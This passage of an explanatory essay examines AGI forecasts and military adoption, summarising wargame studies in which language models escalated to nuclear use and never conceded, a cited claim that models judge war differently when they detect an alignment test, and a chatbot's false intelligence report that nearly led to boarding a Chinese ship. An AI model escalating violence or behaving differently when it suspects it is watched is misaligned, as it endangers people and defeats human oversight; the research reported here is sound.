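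Others had thought such an acceleration unlikely. For METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that six years of AI progress would soon happen in two. Their median estimates were 20% and 8% respectively, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They were considering a tripling of the pace across AI as a whole, whereas METR's central estimate is a doubling at one company. The groups were also so small that one or two different answers could have moved the medians. Still, an estimated doubling within about 15 months makes those low probabilities look less plausible than they did in 2025.

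### Planning with a wide spread of dates

Forecast dates for AGI include 2027, 2042 and 2098, but averaging them would make little sense because the forecasts concern different events. A defence ministry would do better to ask how likely AGI is to arrive before its preparations are complete, and what the consequences would be if AGI arrived earlier or later than expected.

If the ministry needs eight years to train evaluators, build test ranges and write the rules for approving AI in command systems, it can start in 2034 and be ready by the 2042 median. But the 2023 survey's forecast for HLMI, which has a median of 2047, gives a 20% chance by 2031. To be ready by then, the ministry would have had to start in 2023. Few armed forces would ignore a one-in-five chance of an attack because the most likely date was later, and the same reasoning applies to long preparations. Adamczewski recommends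 quoting at least two points of a forecast, such as the 20% and 80% years, for much the same reason.

A ministry can prepare early without treating AGI as certain to come soon. The wide spread of forecast dates is a reason to prefer steps that are useful under most of the forecasts over steps that work only if one of them is correct. Evaluators and test ranges, for example, will be useful for narrow AI and today's general-purpose models even if AGI takes until 2100. Closing a school for radar officers in 2027 makes sense only if AGI can replace them soon, perhaps by 2030. If the experts on the LEAP panel are right, the closure could leave the ministry short of trained people for decades, and experienced instructors are hard to replace.

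More forecasts may not narrow the spread much. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half the variation in its forecasts to disagreement between people and half to each person's own uncertainty, so a ministry that knew which expert to trust would still get a wide range of dates. Agreement among forecasters who expect AGI soon is also weaker confirmation than it seems when they have all looked at METR's charts.

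The dates also depend on policy. Answers to the HLMI question are conditional on science continuing without major disruption, and Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. A government that can influence the pace of AI development should therefore not treat these dates as fixed.

A system could become good enough to check the stock of a naval depot long before anyone calls it AGI, so the date of AGI may be the wrong guide for planning a particular task. A ministry can instead decide in advance which results would justify each step in adopting AI, such as a given error rate in realistic trials that include cases the developers have not seen. It would then move early if AI improves as fast as Lifland and colleagues expect, and would have made no commitment if the improvement takes until the 2050s.

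## Whether armed forces would use AGI

A ministry that had prepared carefully for AGI could still decide not to use it. Whether armed forces would use it is a matter of prediction, and the answer could be yes even if using it would be a mistake. The main argument that they would rests on competition between states:

1. AGI would do some military work better, faster or more cheaply than people.
2. A state that used it would gain on its rivals.
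3. States rarely forgo such gains.
4. Doubts about control would not outweigh them.

In *Military Trends and the Future of Warfare*, Morgan and Cohen (2020) made a short version of this argument about AI in general, writing that the United States had to develop AI because China and Russia were pursuing it so aggressively. But a country can develop AI without trusting it with a given task, and the four premises are much stronger for some tasks than for others.

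### Six kinds of military work

In 2017 JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the Pentagon, saw little military use for AGI. It recommended only a modest programme of AGI research because the field was not advancing quickly, and it thought AI that assisted people was much more promising. Since then the Pentagon has adopted general-purpose models on a large scale, although nobody has shown that any of them is AGI.

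The Pentagon first adopted commercial AI models for staff work. In December 2025 it launched GenAI.mil, a website that gives its workforce access to these models. A critical opinion column in Savage Minds reports that the Pentagon intended the site for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The site started with Google's Gemini and later added Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil. Marine Corps Times reports that staff may use ChatGPT Mil for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret.

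The Pentagon has used AI in intelligence since at least 2017, when its Maven project began. Maven finds and identifies objects in images and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the project in *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. Officials told GAO that the Pentagon had 378 uses of AI as of February 2026.

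GAO examined ten projects in detail, and the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty lists the tasks of several. The US Army wants sensors on its future XM30 fighting vehicle to spot and track enemy drones. The Navy is adding automatic target recognition to uncrewed vessels. Cyber Command and Johns Hopkins University are building a system of agents that combines data from many sources behind one language model. The Marine Corps is testing agents to help battalions and smaller units make decisions in heavy fighting when they have lost contact with headquarters. This last project comes closest to command, but the agents only advise.

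| Task | What AGI might add | Chance of catching a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Staff work | Drafting and checking a complete plan | Good, because an officer can read the draft |
| Intelligence | Explaining what an unusual movement means | Mixed, because analysts can check what the system reports but rarely what it ignores |
| Logistics | Replanning deliveries when a bridge or port is lost | Fairly good, because shortages usually show up before they become disastrous |
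| Cyber operations | Finding and using many weaknesses at once | Poor once an operation starts, because it can spread in seconds |
| Targeting | Noticing facts that make a target unlawful or pointless to attack | Poor when there are only seconds to fire |
| Command | Weighing the whole battle and changing the plan | Poor, because a bad plan may look sound until it fails |

The first premise is well supported for staff work and intelligence, where models short of AGI already save people time. It is less certain for targeting and command. A machine would certainly decide faster than an officer, but METR found that models do worse on work that calls for judgement, so there is little reason to think today's models would decide better. Narrow AI already provides much of the speed, so a force with good narrow systems would gain less from AGI than one that switched to it directly from human crews.

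### Cheap prediction and human judgement

Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argued in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI will make people more important in war. Lindsay developed the idea in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. They treat AI as a way to lower the cost of prediction, by which they mean filling in missing information, such as whether a radar contact is friendly. When a product gets cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheaper bread increases demand for butter. Prediction needs data and judgement, so on this view both should become more valuable as AI improves.

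By judgement they mean deciding how much each outcome matters. A weather forecast gives the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet. A warship facing an unidentified aircraft has the same problem with higher stakes. Let p be the probability that the aircraft is hostile, M the harm of letting a hostile aircraft through, and F the harm of shooting down a friendly one. Firing does less expected harm than waiting when

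p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F ÷ (F + M)

If the captain considers F four times as bad as M, she should fire only when p is above 80%. If she considers M four times as bad, the threshold is 20%. Better AI gives her a better estimate of p, but it doesn't determine F or M. If it produces estimates for a thousand contacts instead of ten, she or someone else has to set F and M for many more cases.

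Lindsay adds that war is a poor setting for prediction machines. He takes eight conditions that favour automation from Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell's work on machine learning. He finds that war makes all of them harder to meet, although armed forces tolerate many errors. He was writing in 2023 about systems that only predict, and he called AGI science fiction. AGI would make some of the eight conditions matter less.

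| Condition that favours automation | The difficulty in war | Would AGI still need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Well-defined inputs and outputs | Hundreds of factors interact | Less, if it can work out which ones matter |
| Many past examples | Every war has unique features | Less, if it learns from a few |
| Clear goals and feedback | Goals are vague, disputed and changing | Yes |
| No long reasoning from background knowledge | Most command decisions depend on it | No, on most definitions of AGI |
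| No need to explain decisions | Superiors demand reasons and courts martial may investigate | Yes, unless people can trust its explanations |
| Tolerance for error | Very low in nuclear operations and hostage rescues | Yes |
| Slow change | Each side keeps adapting to the other | Less, if it learns quickly |
| No physical skill | Fighting is physical and equipment breaks | Yes, unless it can control capable robots |

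Goldfarb and Lindsay's economic argument holds only partly if a machine can also judge. An AGI could study the captain's orders, her earlier decisions and the law, and estimate how she would value F and M in a case nobody had discussed. If such estimates became reliable and easy to obtain, her everyday judgement would lose value, just as her skill at identifying aircraft had.

People would still have to decide what a war was for and which losses were acceptable. Ministers and generals disagree about those questions even when they have the same information, so a machine's answer would be one more opinion, however capable the machine was, unless they had agreed to be bound by it. This suggests that governments would leave people to decide war aims and rules of engagement while delegating much of the judgement needed to apply them.

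### How much a state would gain

Arguments that AGI would give a large advantage often start with software. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked US senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. Mitre, who leads research on emerging risks at the RAND Corporation, thinks such a model could upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace. The Washington Times (2025) quotes his warning that AGI might bring "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon" and give whoever had it first a significant advantage.

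In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) look at military science more broadly. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040, before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had first deployed, the field would have made as much progress as it would have made in a century at the old rate. Those submarines deter a nuclear attack because they are hard to find. Better planning could also give a state an advantage. A change to supply routes may look good for the next five moves and cause a disaster on the eighth, so a side that could plan eight moves ahead could lay traps for one that could plan only five.

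Pruet and colleagues admit that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and that nobody has a sound way to project it. OpenAI also supplies the Pentagon, so it benefits if governments believe that AI will determine national power.

The strongest claim comes from Zweibelson (2026), who argues in *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Marine Corps University Press) that AGI would be a more decisive weapon than the nuclear bomb and that existing military frameworks could not contain it. But he defines AGI as an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in every relevant field, which is superintelligence, and much of his conclusion follows from that definition. An AGI that planned only as well as a good colonel would give its owner a much smaller advantage.

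The political scientist Alex Weisiger expects that smaller advantage. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), written for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, he argues that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, which limits what intelligence can achieve. If an attacker must take one of two roads and the defender tosses a coin to choose which to block, even the cleverest attacker will get through only half the time. The German army that defeated France in 1940 could have been cut off if the Allies had understood its plan sooner, although the victory is often remembered as a triumph of planning. An AGI might have found the best gamble available, but it could still have lost.

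The advantage of speed is also limited. In Ukraine, both sides have countered drones with jamming and simple nets. Weisiger expects any system that gives one side an advantage to become the other side's main target, so a force using AGI would need a constant supply of new equipment. Winning battles may also fail to achieve political goals. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted.

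A RAND report by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) supports his point about supply. One of its examples, which ScienceBlog's *next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes, has 950 cheap drones beating a smaller number of better ones. The calculation uses a model from around the time of the First World War. In the best-known version, by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, every unit can attack any unit on the other side, and

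fighting strength = quality of each unit × (number of units)²

If the other side had 500 drones, each would need to be about 3.6 times as effective to match 950 cheap ones, because (950 ÷ 500)² = 3.61. AI makes such numbers practical because each drone no longer needs its own pilot. The advantage then goes to the country that can build the most drones, which may not be the one with the best AI.

The hardest question is whether AGI could help a country destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they are used. Weisiger assumes that hiding the weapons will remain easier than finding them, but OpenAI's submarine example directly challenges that assumption. The political scientist James Fearon gives a better reason to doubt that such an attack would work in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry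 World House. An attacker would have to destroy almost every weapon on the first attempt, with no realistic way to rehearse, against an enemy using decoys and spare delivery systems. Even a very capable AGI could not give a cautious president much confidence in such a plan.

The second premise therefore holds in a modest form. AGI would probably help a state against its rivals, especially against weaker armed forces without advanced AI, but there is little evidence that it would give a decisive advantage over another great power.

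### Restraint and adoption

Even a modest or imagined advantage may be enough to make a state adopt AGI. The RAND scholar Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, stresses that leaders act on what they believe a technology can do. A government that wrongly expected its rival to gain a wonder weapon would face the same pressure as one that expected this correctly.

States have sometimes given up weapons. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, but these weapons were slow and unpredictable, and added little to the power of a country with a nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union then joined the international ban and secretly expanded its own programme. Restraint is much harder when a weapon is useful. Between the world wars, the main naval powers agreed that submarines should not sink merchant ships without first getting the crews to safety. But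 within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

AGI resembles the submarine more than the biological weapon, because it would have many uses and a state could confine it to the less controversial ones until a war went badly. Drones in Ukraine show how pressure to abandon such limits builds. Scharre, in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, a talk from September 2024, reported that most drones there were still remotely piloted, even in a major war. But those drones depended on a radio link, which an enemy can jam, so a drone that can finish its attack without one has an obvious advantage.

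American policy now openly favours military adoption of AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the whole Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force. GAO reports that his strategy set new deadlines, emphasised a wartime footing and called for models without company usage rules that might limit lawful military applications, a demand that led to a dispute with Anthropic. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to be established by October 2027. The public record on China and Russia is much thinner, but the third premise can influence Washington even if neither country has made the same choice, as long as American leaders expect them to.

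Orders from the top do not guarantee that units will use the technology. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. They may take years to retrain staff, connect old databases and rewrite procedures. The third premise is therefore more useful for predicting whether a state would adopt AGI than when it would.

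### A subordinate that interprets orders

AGI's ability to devise its own ways of achieving a goal makes it attractive, but also gives commanders a reason to dislike it. A narrow missile-defence system can shoot at the wrong object, but it cannot choose to attack a harbour to protect the ship. An AGI told to keep a shipping lane open might consider laying mines, hacking a port or striking a battery on a neutral coast. Even a clever choice could widen the war, or wreck the larger plan because other units were counting on the AGI to do something else.

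Human officers also interpret orders, and good armies want them to. Under mission command, a commander explains the purpose of an operation and leaves the method to subordinates, who can adapt when the plan fails. According to MIT's summary, the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommends looking for ways to use AI that take advantage of mission command.

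This reply shows that interpreting orders does not disqualify a subordinate, but not that a commander should trust an AGI to do it. She has trained with her officers for years, shares their habits and fears, and can have them court-martialled. Officers also tend to make different mistakes from one another. If ten officers each had an independent 1% chance of misreading an order, the chance of all ten misreading it would be 1 in 10²⁰. Ten copies of one model with the same error rate could all misread it about 1% of the time. Officers' mistakes are never fully independent, since a badly written order misleads many people, but copies of a model are far more alike. An enemy who found a decoy that fooled one copy could use it against all of them.

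Realistic testing would ease these doubts, but it is hard to do. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. He argued that nobody could test its software under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for. Military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field, and programmers had flown out to ships by helicopter to fix it. A missile attack lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that. AGI would weaken the point about time, since it might repair its own code within seconds, but the repair would also be untested.

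Such doubts seem more likely to limit how armed forces use AGI than to make them refuse it. Owen Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Military Times (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026) that responsible AI should mean the same thing as AI that works in operations. A commander who agrees will ask for better tests and clearer limits. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, is more pessimistic and expects competition to make states and companies cut corners on safety.

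GAO's findings give some support to Brundage. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on six of the ten projects had identified risks in using their systems in operations. That is partly reassuring, since a team that looks for risks will usually find some. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. Some projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a non-binding memo. Still, the Pentagon has put much less effort into oversight than into speed. Its responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were unfinished in April.

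If AGI arrives, armed forces will very probably use it for staff work, intelligence and logistics, where the gains are clear and people can catch many of the errors. They would probably use it next in cyber operations, because attacks at machine speed leave little time for human approval. Forces that have already automated their defences against missiles and drones would have reason to use AGI there too. Armed forces would probably give AGI formal authority over a campaign last, because generals would have to give up their own role and governments their control over the war.

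Machines could gain informal authority much sooner. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* warns that people tend to trust machines too much as well as too little. An exhausted battalion commander who has approved an agent's last fifty recommendations, all of them sound, may approve the next one without examining it. He would then have delegated the decision to the agent, even though it was still formally an adviser.

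## How general-purpose models have behaved in military decisions

Nobody has yet used an AGI to make a military decision, so the closest evidence comes from general-purpose models. Researchers have had them play national leaders in simulated crises, and armed forces have used them for intelligence and targeting in wars. The simulations measure what a model chooses when no person can overrule it. The wartime cases show more about the people who read a model's output, and people may still have that role when much better systems arrive.

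### The first crisis simulations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of the same model each run an invented country for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, and ran each ten times in each of three scenarios: a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack.

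Researchers measured escalation by giving points to each action: −2 for de-escalation, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models escalated significantly at the start, though they chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones. Most of the models took violent or nuclear action in rare cases. These cases weigh heavily in the scores, since one nuclear attack outweighs 29 acts of de-escalation, but the attacks occurred regardless of how they were scored. The escalation was sudden and followed no predictable pattern.

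The worst results came from GPT-4 Base, a version without the training that makes a chatbot follow instructions and avoid harm. Its stated reason for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." A ministry is unlikely to choose that version as an adviser, so the other models' results are more relevant. Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 from 12 newer models, including OpenAI's o1. The tendency was therefore not limited to the models of 2023, although none of these systems was close to AGI.

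Unlike Rivera and colleagues, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with human players, in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). They had 214 national-security experts work in teams through a fictional crisis between the United States and China, gave OpenAI's models the same crisis, and compared how often the experts and the models chose each action. Nuclear weapons were not among the options. The experts and the models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. When a model had to simulate the discussion within a team, its imaginary players agreed with one another too easily. Telling the model that the players were all pacifists, or all aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference.

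That last result is a failure to understand context, because a fact that should have changed the decision did not. The numbers apply only to models of that time, but the method would also work for an AGI.

### Nuclear crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London (2026) ran longer games with more recent models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a contest over resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival.

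Both sides moved at the same time. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would actually do. It chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. It saw descriptions of the actions without numbers, so it had to work out which were more extreme.

Since a game against itself counts twice, each model appeared 14 times. Payne's percentages correspond to these counts:

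| Step reached, out of 14 appearances | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| All-out nuclear war | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Payne also reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, which is different from the share of games in which someone used a nuclear weapon. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war (bottom row). GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Some of Payne's footnotes say that it chose all-out war, but his main text attributes both cases to accidents.

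GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in one of six appearances and lost every game against the other models. With one, it used them in all eight appearances and won six of its eight games. Its opponents had come to predict restraint. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back. As in Wu and colleagues' tests, Gemini identified the decisive fact but did not act on it.

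The models sometimes reduced their violence, but none chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used many short questions instead of a few long games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

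Every model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Threats were much more common. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. The average across models was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear doctrines, and Jensen and colleagues don't call it bias.

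The models' inconsistency is harder to excuse. A model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43% of the time. In 24% of cases, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek, this happened 42% of the time. But consistency doesn't make a model safe. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it chose nuclear use most often.

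### Prompts, scoring and missing stakes

The two studies seem to contradict each other, with nuclear use in fewer than 2% of answers in one and in most appearances in the other. Part of the explanation is that a game gives a model many chances. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model chose nuclear use on 2% of turns, independently each time, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

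1 − 0.98^16 ≈ 28%

That is well below the 64 to 86% in Payne's games. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the model versions and from the set-up of Payne's games, which includes an opponent who also escalates, a history of broken promises and sometimes a deadline. A low rate on single questions is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave in a long crisis.

The wording of a prompt can greatly change what a model recommends. Jensen and colleagues added two sentences to some scenarios, one saying that the state's survival was at stake and one raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. DeepSeek then chose nuclear options 8.3 percentage points more often, GPT-5.2 4.2 points more often and GLM 4.1 points more often, while the other five models showed no significant change. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent, who found that some models recommend a nuclear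 strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English, which makes it hard to call their recommendations considered judgements.

Payne tied deadlines to particular scenarios, so games with a deadline also had a different story from games without one. He concedes that he can't fully separate the two effects, but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to make the deadline the more likely cause. This is plausible but far from proven, because each model appeared only 14 times.

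The scoring may explain why no model made concessions. Every game in Payne's tournament had a winner, which gave players little reason to accept a small loss to avoid a catastrophe. Payne suggests instead that training may have made it hard for models to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A test in which both sides could lose would help distinguish between these explanations. *WARBENCH* (2026) warns more broadly that military AI systems scored on enemy casualties or captured territory could repeat the mistakes of wars of attrition.

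A multiple-choice test can also leave out the sensible answer. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 19% of their answers on escalation. Across all topics, most of the alternatives the models proposed were close to an existing option, often diplomacy backed by pressure. Missing options therefore probably don't explain the main results.

Human players are a very useful comparison because, like these models, they face no real consequences in a wargame. Payne's tournament had no human players, though he argues that simulations are only useful if researchers calibrate them against human reasoning. Jensen and colleagues left out human answers because experts disagree so much that a fair comparison would need a wide range of them. That is a good reason to recruit many experts, but without human answers, the study can't show whether people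 would have been more restrained than the models.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) makes this claim in its title. If it is right, AGI could make the problem worse, because a system that understood context well would probably be better at recognising an invented war. Good behaviour in a simulation would then be weaker evidence of good behaviour in a real war.

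### The Chinese ship

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. A model can still influence such decisions through the intelligence that leaders read. In spring 2026, a chatbot's mistake came close to causing a confrontation between the United States and China.

During the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated through the US military, as CNN first reported on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Four sources told CNN that the military had moved to intercept the ship. Aircraft were already in the air, and according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, two of the sources said that armed personnel were preparing to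 board.

According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command received information about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii and asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely, discovered the chatbot's role and called off the boarding. CNN couldn't determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

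There is no official account of what happened, and for now the story rests on anonymous sources. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* quotes a defence official as saying that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to "the rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have asked the relevant inspectors general to investigate.

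If CNN's sources are right, the model made the first mistake. The severity of that mistake depends on the cargo, because many parts for nuclear programmes resemble ordinary industrial goods and a human analyst might have misread the manifest too. The analyst's use of the answer looks more serious, because the analyst passed on the model's conclusion without catching the error, in a format that commanders associate with checked intelligence. Justin Lynch, a defence specialist at the Special Competitive Studies Project, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the chatbot was not designed for targeting and probably shouldn't have had that role, according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*.

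The report reached commanders before anyone caught the mistake, but people did stop the boarding, which could fairly be counted as a success for human oversight. The published accounts don't explain what prompted the closer look, so outsiders can't tell whether the mistake was caught by a routine check or by luck. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* relays the sources' claims that similar errors had happened before and that the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching them.

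An AGI would probably misread fewer manifests, but it would also write more convincing reports, which could make its remaining mistakes harder to spot.

### Models in the wars of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military had greatly increased its use of commercial AI, including OpenAI's models, after October 2023, partly to transcribe, translate and search intelligence. Microsoft, which supplied the service, said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. A supplier would have difficulty finding such evidence because it can't normally see what happens on a customer's own computers.

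According to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that his forces had used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets in the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026. He also said that people approved the strikes. He is the only official source for much of this information.

The claims about particular models come from anonymous sources. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) first reported that the military had used Anthropic's tools in the attack, and CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* confirmed this with two sources. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* cites multiple sources who said that tools such as Claude had sifted data and flagged potential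 targets for commanders. The military's use of Claude is likely, since several news organisations reported it, but the Pentagon has not said exactly how it used the model.

Other claims are only allegations. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) cites media reports that the US military also used Claude in its operation to capture Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* describes an internal Pentagon memo that hinted at uses in nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Those uses could be anything from summarising maintenance records to advising on a launch.

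The most serious case is the strike on a primary school in Minab on the first day of the war. United Nations investigators counted 157 dead, about 123 of them children. The Western Journal, citing Bloomberg, reports that Pentagon investigators blamed outdated intelligence, flawed imagery and overreliance on the Maven system. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame humans rather than AI.

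These accounts may describe the same failure. According to Air Force Times, the military took the coordinates from intelligence that nobody had updated to show the school. The Azerbaijani news agency Report, citing CNN, said commanders had ignored a warning that the information was badly out of date. A narrow system, a general-purpose model or a human planner could have made the same error using that intelligence. The reports do not establish that a general-purpose model chose the school, so the strike is better evidence about the checking of information than about how such models judge targets. An AGI might have noticed that the intelligence was old and requested a recent photograph, but this would have helped only if someone had acted on the request.

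### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) demonstrated it with students and members of the public, who decided from uncertain images whether a simulated drone should attack. A robot then gave its opinion. Its disagreements were random, but participants reversed most of the decisions it disagreed with, and their accuracy fell substantially.

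An experiment with serving police gave a more reassuring result. For *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave more than a hundred Dutch officers recommendations from a mock predictive-policing system. The officers tended to trust and follow advice that matched their professional judgement, and explanations from the system made no difference to their trust. So trained staff don't accept everything a machine recommends. But their judgement protects them only if they have already formed an opinion, and an analyst who asks a chatbot what a ship is carrying usually hasn't. It also doesn't protect them when they already share the system's error.

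Chatbots may make matters worse by agreeing with their users. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes research at Wharton in which people spent less and less time checking a model's answers and relied on its judgement even when they knew it was wrong. Researchers at Princeton found that a popular chatbot's agreeable replies made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. Neither finding is specific to soldiers, but several sources told CNN that younger intelligence analysts in particular tend to trust these tools too readily, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*.

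A simple calculation shows why a human in the loop may add little. Suppose a system makes N recommendations, of which a fraction e are wrong. The reviewer properly examines a fraction r of them and spots an error in an examined case with probability d. The number of errors that get through is

N × e × (1 − r × d)

If 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who examines them all and has a 90% chance of spotting each error will miss about two. If the reviewer examines only one recommendation in ten and approves the rest, about 18 errors will get through, even though a person has formally approved every recommendation.

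Suppose a better system makes only a tenth as many errors, and this reassures the reviewer enough to check one case in ten instead of all of them. About two errors again get through, so almost all of the benefit is time saved for the reviewer. The numbers are invented, and real reviewers may not relax that much, but an AGI could leave a force no safer than before in this way.

Time pressure lowers r. Air Force Times relays a *Washington Post* report that the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. One person checking 1,000 targets over those 24 hours would have under 90 seconds for each, while a team of 20 dividing the targets would have almost half an hour for each. Planners can also check many targets before a war starts, so missed errors are not always due to the pace of the strikes. The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, a retired general who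 once ran Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also described targeting as a neglected career that the military had struggled to staff since at least 2017.

More reviewers won't help much if they see only what the system saw. If a reviewer checks a recommended target against the same outdated database entry the system used, the two will match, so d is close to zero and reviewing every case changes almost nothing. A recent photograph of the building, or a call to someone who can read a cargo manifest, would raise d even if the AI didn't improve.

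## Whether a machine that understands context should decide on the use of force

Human review of a machine's targets makes sense as long as people can catch some of the machine's errors. Its purpose is less obvious if the machine judges better than the reviewer. Suppose an AGI judges the context of an attack as well as the best officer in the force, and realistic trials have shown this. No existing system meets that standard, and perhaps none ever will. The assumption is still useful because it sets aside the many objections to autonomous weapons that concern what machines cannot do. The remaining objections concern who should decide to kill, even when the machine would decide well.

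### Three duties that call for judgement

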